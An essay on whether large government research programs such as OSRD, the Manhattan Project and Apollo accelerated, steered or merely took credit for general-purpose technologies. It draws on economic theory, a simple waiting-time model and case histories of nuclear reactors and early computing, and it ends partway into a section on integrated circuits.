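# Whether Large Government Science Programs Have Accelerated or Steered General-Purpose Technologies

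## What it means for a program to speed up, steer or take credit for a technology

Governments pay for research in two broad ways. In a directed program, the funder specifies the goal, and the work is usually under central management. The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War and the Apollo Moon landings are the best-known examples, and the Human Genome Project is a later one. In diffuse funding, the government spreads its money over many projects that researchers or firms propose, as the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation mostly do.

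Public money helped fund many technologies that later spread through the whole economy. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) lists jet engines, radar, nuclear power, GPS and the internet. Such a list shows that the government was involved, but not whether public money made these technologies arrive sooner or take a different form, or whether another laboratory would have produced them at about the same time.

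Any verdict on the wartime radar program depends on an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Medical researchers estimate counterfactuals by leaving some patients untreated, but there is no comparable United States that went through the 1940s without the program. Bloom and colleagues call moonshots "highly selected episodes with no obvious counterfactual", and the selection is as much of a problem as the missing comparison. Governments tend to start crash programs when a goal looks urgent and within reach, which is also when other people are probably working on it. Later writers then remember the programs that worked. The economist Zvi Griliches worried about this in 1958, after estimating a return of 700 percent a year on research into hybrid corn. As Bloom and colleagues recount, such a figure is like the return on a successful oil well, leaving out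 the cost of the dry holes.

### General-purpose technologies

The technologies that matter most here are the ones economists call general-purpose. The usual definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, working paper 1992, journal article 1995) and has three criteria. The technology is pervasive, because it performs a generic function that a great many industries need. It keeps improving, so the function gets cheaper or better over time. And it prompts invention in the industries that use it. An advance in the technology makes it more profitable for users to innovate, and their innovations make it more profitable to improve the technology.

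Electricity shows why the third criterion matters. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and over 80 percent by 1930. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so factory owners had to group machines by how much power they needed and keep them near the engine. Electricity made power cheaper, but small motors also let owners put each machine where the work called for it, and they rebuilt their factories accordingly.

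Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identify binary logic as the generic function of computers. A washing machine or a mechanical watch goes through a series of steps, most of which a circuit of on-off elements can reproduce. This approach uses components wastefully, but it became economical once they were cheap enough. The price of a kilobit of memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent by the early 1990s.

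Economists now usually class AI as a general-purpose technology too. *AI and the Economy* (2026) and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) both find that it meets all three criteria, and the OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025) reached the same conclusion about generative AI, though more cautiously. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) contrast general-purpose technologies with ordinary innovations, which stop raising productivity growth once they have spread through the market.

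*Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) disputes that language models are a general-purpose technology. It applies a stricter test, from the economist Richard Lipsey and coauthors, under which such a technology must also be a single recognizable thing. The paper argues that language models are not one thing, and that they might prove too unreliable outside familiar data to be useful across the economy. The second objection is weaker now, because later surveys find applications in nearly every sector. The first is a fair point about definitions, though computers would also have some trouble meeting that requirement.

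Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, observed that most of the major general-purpose technologies of the twentieth century needed several decades of public support, often military, before they were viable. Ruttan also predicted that without substantial additional public support, private firms were unlikely to become an important source of new ones in the following decades, because they lack patient capital. US private investment in AI then reached $286 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. This doesn't refute Ruttan, because AI also drew on decades of publicly funded research. But it suggests caution about calling any program indispensable, since that implies private firms would never have done the same work.

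### Acceleration, steering and shift of credit

Acceleration means that a technology arrives earlier than it would have without the program. Historians cannot observe when it would otherwise have arrived, so they have to infer that date from how far along rival groups were, or from when somebody else built it independently. If a program delivers a device in 1945 that others would have built in 1950, it deserves credit for five years' use of the device, but not for everything that people did with it afterwards. With a general-purpose technology, those five years can still be worth a great deal, because many of the inventions that depend on it may arrive earlier too.

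A program steers a technology if it makes a lasting change to the designs or topics people pursue, whether or not anything arrives sooner. The evidence to look for is a shift in the distribution of patents, papers or working designs that outlasts the funding and does not appear in comparable fields. For example, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most American civilian research for the war, concentrated on applications and largely took the basic science as given. This redirected thousands of people for about five years, but it counts as steering only if some of them, or their students, stayed on the new topics after 1945.

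*The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality* (Foray, 2024) uses the term "directional adjustment costs" for what a research system loses when funders steer scientists away from the problems they would have chosen themselves. Whether a change in research topics is a benefit therefore depends on what the same scientists would otherwise have found.

The remaining possibility is a shift of credit. The same result would have appeared at about the same time without the program, but people attribute it to the program instead of to someone else.

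OSRD contracts show how hard it can be to distinguish accelerating a technology from taking credit for it. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) quotes a 1948 account of why leading companies refused the agency's first patent terms. The government was asking for research close to the companies' regular work, which might produce inventions they "might be expected to make at some future date" in their own programs. Other contracts paid for minor adaptations of things the contractor had already invented. If the companies were right, the first kind of contract led the same inventor to the same invention sooner, which is acceleration. The second kind added rather little, and a history that lists the product as an achievement of the program shifts credit from the contractor to the program.

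The companies had an interest in making these claims, since they were bargaining over ownership. Patent records can't show who deserves credit either, because the name on a patent partly reflects a negotiation. OSRD used two standard clauses, one favoring the government's title to an invention and one favoring the contractor's, and generally gave industrial firms the second.

A program can also have several effects at once. It might lead to a device being built a few years earlier, set its basic design for decades, and take credit for components that would have been developed anyway.

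### Spillovers, crowding out and lock-in

Counting a program's own inventions would be a poor measure of its effect, even if it were clear who deserved credit for them, because some of the effects occur outside the program.

A spillover is a benefit to firms or people who neither paid for the research nor did it. For example, Griliches estimated that almost all the gain from hybrid corn went to consumers, through lower prices and larger harvests, rather than to seed and corn producers. Spillovers matter especially for directed programs, whose own products often have a single user. Ergas (1987), in *Does Technology Policy Matter?*, compared the technology policies of seven rich countries and judged that the results of such programs had limited direct commercial use in all of them. The programs contributed more indirectly, through skills and technical knowledge that people carried into commercial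 work.

Crowding out occurs when public spending displaces research that firms would otherwise have done. It needn't involve money. OSRD asked companies, in the words of the same 1948 account, to "take their best men off their own problems", and scientists working on radar were unavailable for other research. The severity of the problem therefore depends largely on the supply of trained people, and Ergas thought it milder in the United States than in Britain or France because the American scientific workforce was much larger. The Congressional Budget Office (1991) examined a similar concern within the federal budget, asking whether large civilian "megaprojects", then expected to cost $23 billion over five years, tended to squeeze out smaller research programs. Crowding in is the reverse case, in which public research leads firms to do more of their own.

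Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because later investment builds on it, even if an alternative might have been better. For example, the owner of a factory laid out around belts and shafts has buildings, machines and trained workers that suit that arrangement, so a new source of power has to be better by enough to cover the cost of replacing them. Lock-in can turn a temporary government push into steering. It also makes steering hard to evaluate, since nobody has spent decades improving the design that lost.

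### Directed and diffuse funding as a scale

Few real programs are fully directed or fully diffuse. Ergas described "mission-oriented" research as concentrated in three ways at once: a few agencies make the decisions, a few technologies get the money, and a few large firms do much of the work. In practice, a program can have some of these features without the others. (Ergas contrasted mission-oriented research with "diffusion-oriented" policy, typical of Germany, Switzerland and Sweden, which spreads technical capability through industry and is somewhat different from diffuse research funding.)

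OSRD chose research goals in two different ways, though people remember it as the model of top-down research. On the weapons side, research ideas came from OSRD staff, the military or an Allied government, and generally not from scientists at large. OSRD's medical committee set priorities with the National Research Council, then invited investigators to propose projects and funded the ones that reviewers graded highly, which is fairly close to how the National Institutes of Health works today.

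OSRD concentrated its funding more in some fields than in others. Gross and Sampat report that over a third of the money went to MIT and Caltech, and over 90 percent to ten states. Radar work took place mainly in a single building at MIT, because every part had to work with every other part. Medical problems were easier to divide, so the agency spread them across institutions. A program with a fixed goal can still try several methods. In early 1942 the fission program was planning pilot plants for five ways of obtaining bomb material, because nobody knew which would succeed.

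Programs also differ in who does the work. OSRD contracted research out to universities and firms, which was radical at the time. Countries still differed on this four decades later. Ergas reports that government laboratories carried out 47 percent of government-financed research in France in 1983, against 26 percent in the United States. Foray argues that the difference affects spillovers. University scientists also teach, so a grant to them helps train the next cohort, while a government laboratory with a set task does much less training.

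Secrecy is separate from central direction. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to nearly unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it. Apollo was just as centrally directed, but it was public and televised. Secret results can't spill over until someone releases them. Secrecy also makes it harder to reconstruct what would have happened without the program, because outsiders may be duplicating the work unnoticed.

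The table shows the scale of the main wartime and Cold War programs, with federal energy research for comparison. The OSRD figures are from Gross and Sampat, and the rest are from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

| Program | Years | Cost | Stated goal | Share of US GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
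| OSRD | 1940–46 | $536 million ($7.5 billion in 2020 dollars) | Weapons, devices and medical treatments for the war | Not available |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | Build an atomic bomb | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) | Land Americans on the Moon and return them safely | 0.4% |
| Federal energy technology research | 1974–2008 | $118 billion in 2008 dollars | Several, including diverse sources, commercial viability and environmental protection | 0.1% |

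The first two rows are connected because OSRD started the fission work and handed it to the Army in 1943. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy the wartime effort often invoke the Manhattan Project, even though OSRD ran the broader program. The Human Genome Project and the government computing initiatives of the 1980s were far smaller than the Manhattan Project or Apollo relative to the economy.

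Energy research cost more than Apollo in total, over a much longer period, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the energy programs of the 1970s generally have a poorer reputation. It attributes this more to goals and customers than to money. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing each had one clear test of success and one buyer, the government. Energy technologies had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and had to sell in a market. General-purpose technologies look more like energy technologies in that their users are spread across many industries and no single date marks the work as finished.

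## What economic theory predicts

### Why firms do too little research

The usual economic case for public research funding is that firms can't keep most of the benefit of what they discover, so they do less research than would be worth doing. Richard Nelson made this case for basic science in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow extended it to invention more broadly in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

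Arrow treated invention as the production of information. A firm can pass on what it has learned at almost no cost, so society gains most if everyone can use it free, but then the firm earns nothing for the discovery. Charging for information is also difficult, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. Patents help only in part. Arrow's example is the discovery that some metal resists high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that reason, every inventor who then thought of testing similar metals, and everyone who benefited from those inventors' results.

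In theory, private firms underinvest most in basic research, because its results are mainly useful as a starting point for other research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson judged that most of his 1959 paper's argument had held up, although people have patented some basic results. Research is also risky, and a firm can't buy insurance against failure because insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large corporation can in effect insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

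Arrow also found a bias against major inventions, because the inventor captures a smaller share of their benefit. In a hypothetical industry, competing firms make and sell a product for $60 a unit. Customers would take 100 units if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. An invention that cuts the cost to $50 earns its inventor a royalty of $10 on each of 40 units, or $400. That is 89 percent of the $450 that society would gain if every firm could use the invention free. An invention that cuts the cost to $10 would bring society $3,250 if it were free to use, but the inventor's best royalty is $45 on each of 45 units, or $2,025, which is 62 percent of the gain. Since the price of computer memory fell several hundredfold in two decades, the bias could be large for general-purpose technologies.

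These arguments do not favor directed programs over diffuse funding, and a general shortage of research does not imply that any particular project would have gone undone without public funding. If anything, Arrow leaned toward diffuse funding at the start, when there is little basis for preferring one line of research to another. He suggested beginning with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information came in.

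### Inventors who wait for users, and users who wait for inventors

Arrow's inventor is paid for only part of the benefit that an invention brings to others. With a general-purpose technology, this is true of both the firms that make it and the firms that use it. A transistor maker decides how much to spend on better transistors based on its own expected sales, and doesn't count the profits that hearing-aid makers will earn from them. The hearing-aid makers don't count how their new designs will benefit the transistor maker. The industries that buy transistors also help one another unintentionally, because one industry's orders pay for improvements that all the others can use.

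Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if the makers and users of a component deal with each other only through ordinary sales, both will innovate too little and too late. Each side also has to guess what the other will do. A user may reasonably wait to redesign a product until the component is cheap, while the component's maker waits for more users before investing to make it cheap.

A government can break this deadlock by funding both sides or by promising to buy the early output. This is a reason to favor directed programs that the Nelson and Arrow argument does not provide. However, Bresnahan and Yin point out in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* that exploiting a general-purpose technology requires people to coordinate on one technical direction, which leaves them less choice afterwards. If a single firm controls the chosen technology, barriers to entry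 can keep users from moving to something better. Bresnahan and Yin think an economy can eventually get around such a bottleneck, but only under certain conditions, including that users want fundamentally different things. A program that solves the coordination problem is therefore likely to steer the technology as well, even if no one intended it to.

Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that research policy in a crisis has to go beyond the Nelson and Arrow framework, which is mostly about how much research gets done. In a war or a pandemic, it also matters when the results arrive, whether there is a backup if one approach fails, and whether separate groups' work fits together. Spending that would look wasteful in ordinary times can therefore make sense in a crisis.

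### A model of waiting times

A simple model helps separate acceleration, steering and shifts of credit. Suppose a discovery has the same chance of arriving each year until somebody makes it. If the yearly rate is λ, the expected wait is 1/λ years. When two groups work independently, their rates add up, and each group's chance of being first is its share of the combined rate. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

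Suppose private researchers would solve a problem at a rate of 0.10 per year, so the expected wait is 10 years. The government then starts a program with people who would not otherwise have worked on the problem, which adds 0.15 to the rate. The total rate rises to 0.25 and the expected wait falls to 4 years, so the program accelerates the solution by six years on average. The probability that the program solves the problem first is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6.

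Now suppose the program hires its staff away from the private groups. The private rate drops to 0.02 and the program's rate is 0.08. The total is still 0.10 and the expected wait is still 10 years, but the program is first with probability 0.8, so the hiring only shifts credit from the private groups to the program.

| Illustrative case | Private rate | Program rate | Expected wait | Chance that the program is first |
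|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0.10 | none | 10 years | none |
| Program adds new researchers | 0.10 | 0.15 | 4 years | 0.6 |
| Program halves the private effort | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 years | 0.75 |
| Program only moves researchers | 0.02 | 0.08 | 10 years | 0.8 |

In these cases, the more often the program comes first, the less time it saves. So the fact that a government laboratory developed a technology first is weak evidence that it sped up the technology's development.

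Estimating the time a program saved from how far behind its rivals were can be misleading. In this model, a group that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same expected wait ahead of it. When the program with new researchers wins, the private groups are on average 10 years from success, so 10 years is the right estimate of what the program saved on that occasion. It wins 60 percent of the time, so its average saving is six years. When the program that took its rivals' staff wins, the few people left in the private groups are on average 50 years from success. A historian comparing the two sides at that moment would credit the program with saving 50 years, when on average it saved none.

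Redundancy is also worth more in an emergency. One team with a rate of 0.10 takes 10 years on average. Adding a second identical team saves five years, a third saves another 20 months, and a fourth only 10 more. Few funders would pay for the fourth team in peacetime, but in a war those 10 months might be worth almost any price. Teams that try different methods also protect against dead ends. If each of five methods has an independent 50 percent chance of being unworkable, the chance that at least one works is still 97 percent.

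Modeling steering requires rival designs. Suppose designs A and B do the same job, and whichever arrives first becomes the standard through lock-in. Without a program, A arrives at a rate of 0.06 per year and B at 0.04, so the expected wait is 10 years and A wins with probability 0.6. A program then moves researchers from A to B, changing the rates to 0.02 and 0.08. The expected wait is still 10 years, but B now wins with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, so industry probably ends up with a different technology. Without lock-in, the effect would fade once somebody built A and users could switch to it.

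A program can also steer and accelerate at once. If it adds 0.15 to B and affects no one else, the wait falls to 4 years and B wins with probability 0.76. If B is the worse design, the extra speed still makes up for the change of design as long as B is at least 55 percent as valuable as A, assuming a discount rate of 5 percent a year and ignoring the program's cost. So a fairly poor design can be worthwhile if it comes early enough, provided the wait would really have been ten years otherwise.

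Assuming a constant rate leaves out prerequisites. Many inventions are nearly impossible until some component becomes cheap, and then several people manage them within a few years. Suppose the private rate is 0.10 a year for five years and then jumps to 0.50. The expected wait is 5.1 years without a program and 3.3 years with one that adds 0.15 to the rate throughout. The program saves less than two years, compared with six under a constant rate. Governments tend to start large programs when a goal looks within reach, so this version may often be closer to the truth.

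### How fast the supply of researchers can grow

Whether a program adds researchers or merely moves them depends largely on how many more people are available to hire. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that few are available in the short run. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when the government spends more, a good part of the money raises the wages of people already doing research.

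Using wage data from a large US household survey, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering, and concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, did not get the same raises. This supports Goolsbee's explanation, since general prosperity would probably have raised their pay too.

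Higher wages also affect firms that get no public money. Goolsbee, quoted by Postrel, gives the example of a computer manufacturer without federal funding that has to pay its electrical engineers more because the government is hiring electrical engineers. Such a firm may do less research, so public money can crowd out private research even at companies outside the program.

This effect can be roughly applied to the model. If a funder expects a program to add 0.15 and that estimate is 30 to 50 percent too high, the program adds between 0.10 and 0.12. The expected wait is then between 4.6 and 5 years instead of 4, which preserves most of the acceleration. If higher wages also halve the private rate, the wait is between 6 and 6.7 years. By Goolsbee's estimates, then, a program would be considerably less effective but would still do far more than shift credit. It would only shift credit if it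 took about as much from rivals working on the same problem as it added.

A program can also draw staff from unrelated work. It then does speed up its own technology, but it delays whatever those people would otherwise have discovered, and an evaluation of the program's technology alone will not count that delay.

The program's length also matters. A five-year program must rely mostly on people who are already trained, while over twenty years higher pay can attract students into the field. The government can also pay for their training directly. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer 2001) examines the choice between these two kinds of subsidy. In the model, money for training does little to shorten the wait at first but raises the total rate later, without taking anyone from the private groups. On this reasoning, crash programs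 should be more prone to crowding out than long ones, unless they start when many qualified people are out of work or underused.

### How often somebody else makes the same discovery

The time a program can save also depends on how soon others would have succeeded without it. In 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton proposed that others nearly always would have. He called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples" and held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery that only one person made needs a special explanation, such as others hearing about it and stopping work on the problem.

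In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) called discoveries "inevitable" only in a qualified sense, since the chance of a solution within a given time depends on how many researchers work on the problem. Nobody knows how many are needed, because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many people worked on the same problem and failed. If a funder reduces its support to a single grant to avoid "wasteful duplication", the discovery might not happen in that period. So although Merton's theory seems to imply that most famous programs took credit for advances that were coming anyway, it is also partly an argument for paying several groups to work on the same hard problem.

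Merton also thought that a scientific genius was equivalent to many other scientists, because it would take that many to rediscover what the genius found. If so, counting the scientists a program hires away from private work understates crowding out. A program that hires a few of the ablest people in a field could greatly lower the private rate of discovery while leaving most of the private staff in place.

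Lists of multiples, discoveries made independently by two or more people, are weaker evidence for inevitability than they seem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had collected about 150 cases by 1922, and Merton later used 264. Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarizes the psychologist's own papers, that chance could account for nearly all the variation in how many people made each discovery on these lists. The variation fits a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. If each possible discovery had one discoverer on average, for example, 26 percent would have two or more, enough to fill a list, but 37 percent would have none. Simonton concluded that scientific advance is largely indeterminate because many possible discoveries never happen.

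*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) supports Merton's view with far more data. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that had largely displaced the earlier work they drew on most, and looked for papers that displaced the same predecessor. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems within about a year of each other. Breakthroughs often came in such groups, but the group sizes did not fit a Poisson distribution because a few predecessors had far more successors than chance would produce. Li and colleagues also reanalyzed the older lists and found the same long tail, which contradicts Simonton's result.

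This is good evidence that certain problems draw many researchers at once, but not that breakthroughs are inevitable. The sample contains only papers that succeeded, so it can't show how many possible breakthroughs nobody made. Two papers that displace the same predecessor may also have done rather different things. The measure also has two technical flaws, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). A single missing citation can swing a paper's score from one extreme to the other, and the measure can miss simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites the other. The second flaw would make it undercount simultaneous discoveries.

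Church and Turing also illustrate how a discovery can be bound to happen even if its form isn't settled in advance. Li and colleagues suggest that science would still have advanced if Church's framework had become the dominant one, and that funding affects how and when breakthroughs happen more than whether they do. A program could therefore accelerate or steer a discovery that would have happened anyway.

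For ordinary research, duplication is fairly rare. Reviewing the evidence, Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* estimates that roughly 2 to 3 percent of papers have an independent duplicate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies about 2.5 percent per project if they were halfway through on average. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, the figure was 2.9 percent of proteins. Official disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of US patent applications.

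Clancy then used the same constant-rate reasoning as the model above. If a project takes a year and has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being duplicated in that time, the chance that nobody else would produce the result within twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. Clancy guesses that the yearly chance might be 10 percent for an important idea, which would reduce the chance of a twenty-year gap to 12 percent. There is good evidence that important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group, and proteins that looked likely to produce highly cited papers had more teams working on them.

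Periods when scientists were isolated from each other give some idea of what happens over longer times. During the First World War, scientists were cut off from colleagues on the other side, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely touched. After the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet mathematician helped the statistician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had been unsolved for 20 years, though Diaconis had asked everyone in America who might know. These cases suggest that separate research communities can easily come to study different things, which makes it more plausible that steering research can have lasting effects.

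Clancy concludes that science's major discoveries would mostly have been made by someone else anyway, that minor ones might not have been, and that the discoveries most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. This weakens the case for directed programs, because their goals usually look important to other people too, and someone else would probably have reached them soon. Diffuse funding pays for many results that nobody else would have produced for decades. Most of those results don't matter much, but a few matter a great deal. The case for directed programs is clearest when a goal is plainly valuable but private researchers still stay away, for instance because it costs too much or has no paying customer.

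### Whether a funder can choose a better direction

Researchers and firms that choose their own projects don't necessarily choose the ones that are best for society. *The Direction of Innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) models firms that choose among possible inventions. In the model, firms race toward easy projects because a rival might otherwise finish first. They also neglect inventions that are valuable mainly for the later work they make possible, because most of that value goes to others. This neglect should be worst for general-purpose technologies, which are valuable largely because of what their users go on to invent.

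Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, found that competition puts too many researchers on the most valuable problems, which they then solve too soon relative to the rest. The constant-rate model gives a simplified version of this. Suppose that one team with a rate of 0.10 is already working on a problem worth $100 million to whoever solves it. A second identical team can join the race or take a neglected problem worth $50 million. At a discount rate of 5 percent, joining is worth $40 million to the second team and the neglected problem is worth $33 million, so it joins. But most of its gain comes at the first team's expense. Joining adds only $13 million to the total, by bringing the solution forward, while the neglected problem would have added $33 million. (A severe cost of delay would change this, which is why duplication can still make sense in a crisis.)

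A funder could pay the second team to work on the neglected problem, but it would have to know which problem that is and roughly how much the answer is worth. Bryan and Lemus show that an efficient policy has to depend on the properties of inventions that firms would not make if left alone, and the least is known about these inventions. Patents and prizes don't remove this need for information, because they reward inventions after they are made. Common policies of this kind can even leave society worse off than no policy.

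A funder that picks a research direction may not change what scientists work on. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, raises this possibility for grants aimed at particular diseases. Some applicants may have gone to a particular institute only because it had money. If they presented work they already wanted to do in the funder's terms, the funder changed little about the research except how it was described.

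Economists who worked closely with the military were early skeptics of officials' judgment. Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought that governments avoided risky research and centralized too much. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, Hitch compared two ways of buying aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money, the Army flew them against each other, and the winner got a production contract. By the time Hitch was writing, the Air Force usually chose among drawings. Companies made optimistic promises, the Air Force tended to favor the most optimistic ones, and it was then stuck with a single supplier that faced no competition.

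Hitch objects to choosing too early, so his argument still allows a funder to choose later. A government following Arrow's advice would pay for several approaches, require the groups to share what they learn, and narrow the field as results come in. A central funder is better placed to get results shared, because competing firms have good reasons to keep theirs secret. But developing several designs at once is expensive. The Air Force said it chose early because a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop. A funder is therefore most likely to narrow the field too soon on the projects where a wrong choice would cost the most.

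## Case histories of technologies that grew out of military and space programs

Historians have mostly studied the counterfactual question one technology at a time. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) brought together six such histories and argued that these general-purpose technologies would have arrived more slowly, or not at all, without the American military and the agencies close to it. Ruttan gave as much weight to the equipment these agencies bought as to the research they funded.

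| Technology | What the government did | What Ruttan thought would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production with interchangeable parts | Ran armories and placed large gun contracts in the early 1800s | Private gunmakers could not have paid for the machinery; no length of delay given |
| Aircraft | Tested designs in wind tunnels and bought military planes | Airliners, and especially jets, would have come much more slowly; no length given |
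| Nuclear power | Built the atomic bomb and submarine reactors | Nobody would have developed it |
| Computers and semiconductors | Paid for early computers and bought most of the first integrated circuits | At least ten years later |
| Internet | Built the network it grew from | Perhaps at least another ten years later |
| Satellites | Developed the missiles that launched them | No launch vehicles, so a substantial delay; no length given |

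Only two of the six technologies, computers and the internet, have an estimate of how many years they would have been delayed without the military. *Military Procurement and Technology Development* (Ruttan 2005) takes its estimate of a decade for computers from earlier histories by Paul Edwards and Kenneth Flamm. Because computers helped productivity growth recover in the 1990s, Ruttan infers that without the military they would not have had this effect until at least the start of the next century. The internet needed cheap computers, so its estimated delay partly counts the same decade again.

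The assumption that such a delay would have stayed the same length is doubtful. Other firms and countries would have kept working on computers, so an industry ten years behind in 1950 might have been much less than ten years behind by 1990.

There is better evidence that the computer industry would have started later without the military. The Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1946. Remington Rand, an office equipment company, then bought the two pioneering computer firms, whose founders were disappointed by how little interest it took in commercial machines. IBM entered the market because of the Korean War and later built 54 computers for SAGE, the Air Force's air defense network.

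In *Review article*, a hostile review of Ruttan's book, Brauer (2007) replies that John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in the United States and Konrad Zuse in Germany all had working digital computers by 1941. Neither machine did what ENIAC did, since Zuse's used relays and the American one solved only one kind of problem. Still, several people were close to inventing the computer, while few companies wanted to manufacture it, so military money probably made more difference to the manufacturing than to the invention.

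### From the bomb to the light-water reactor

Nuclear power is the only one of these technologies that Ruttan thought would never have arrived without military programs. He argued that if the US government had not feared a German bomb, it would not have paid for the Manhattan Project or its plants for enriching uranium (raising the proportion of the isotope that splits easily). Without enriched uranium, the Navy would probably not have built nuclear submarines, and without a nuclear navy there would have been no program to build power stations. Ruttan also cited Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the nuclear industry, who guessed that physicists would have treated fission as a mostly academic subject and built small reactors to make isotopes for medicine and industry.

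The argument that nuclear power depended on the bomb program is weakest where it relies on the need for enriched uranium. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, on natural uranium, and Britain and Canada later built power stations that used it too. Both countries had also worked on the bomb, so their reactors don't show what would have happened in a peaceful world. But the oil shortages of the 1970s would have given governments a reason to look at fission again, so it is easier to defend the claim that nuclear power would have arrived decades later without the bomb program than the claim that it would never have arrived. Brauer doubts that nuclear power is a general-purpose technology, since it supplied only 20 percent of American electricity and 8 percent of the country's total energy.

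Nuclear power is better evidence of steering. Most reactors need a coolant to carry heat out of the core and a moderator to slow the neutrons. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Other designs use heavy water, or graphite with a gas coolant.

In 1950 the Navy chose a light-water reactor for its first nuclear submarine, which needed a compact one. Three years later President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech committed the country to civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission then joined a Pennsylvania utility to build a light-water plant at Shippingport. Ruttan calls the choice of design a direct consequence of the Navy's decision.

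The commission also backed other designs. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the commission ran a demonstration program that brought together promising experimental reactors, manufacturers and utilities to create a market. By 1962, seven prototype plants were operating with various coolants and moderators. This is close to the broad start that Arrow recommended.

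Utilities settled on light-water reactors before they had much information about the alternatives. General Electric and Westinghouse, which both made light-water reactors, began offering complete plants at a fixed price in 1963. Demand for electricity was growing fast, the fixed price removed much of the uncertainty, and both companies won their first full-scale commercial orders. The utilities did little nuclear research themselves and, in Ruttan's words, assumed that a reactor was "just another way to boil water". American experiments with other types of power reactor had ended by the mid-1960s.

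Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributed the dominance of light water reactors to lock-in driven by experience. An early lead attracts buyers, and what they learn improves the design further. Light water was widely considered inferior to other designs, but the Navy had developed it early and heavily, and it was entrenched by the time the others were ready.

The dates fit Cowan's account of how light water got its lead. It is harder to establish that light water was worse than the alternatives, because nobody built enough reactors of other types in the United States to find out what they would have cost after the same amount of practice. Britain built a long series of gas-cooled reactors, and some ran far over schedule and budget, which is a reason not to assume that the alternatives were cheap.

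Light-water reactors proved expensive. Construction costs for plants of similar size quadrupled after inflation in little more than a decade, and no American utility ordered a new plant after 1978. *History of Technology Policy*, a study of the American nuclear industry, counts 218 reactors ordered and 102 canceled after 1975, at a loss of about $74 billion to shareholders and customers. It blames President Carter, who turned against nuclear expansion to discourage other countries from acquiring weapons. But Carter took office only in 1977, and the timing better fits Ruttan's explanation of cost combined with safety, health and environmental concerns. If Cowan is right about the design, the military program brought nuclear power forward by decades and gave the industry a reactor it might not otherwise have chosen.

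### A guaranteed buyer for integrated circuits

Researchers at Bell Labs, the private research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better switches and amplifiers. The RAND paper *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that historians have found no sign that military demand prompted the work. Bell kept the device from the military until a week before announcing it, for fear that officials would classify it.

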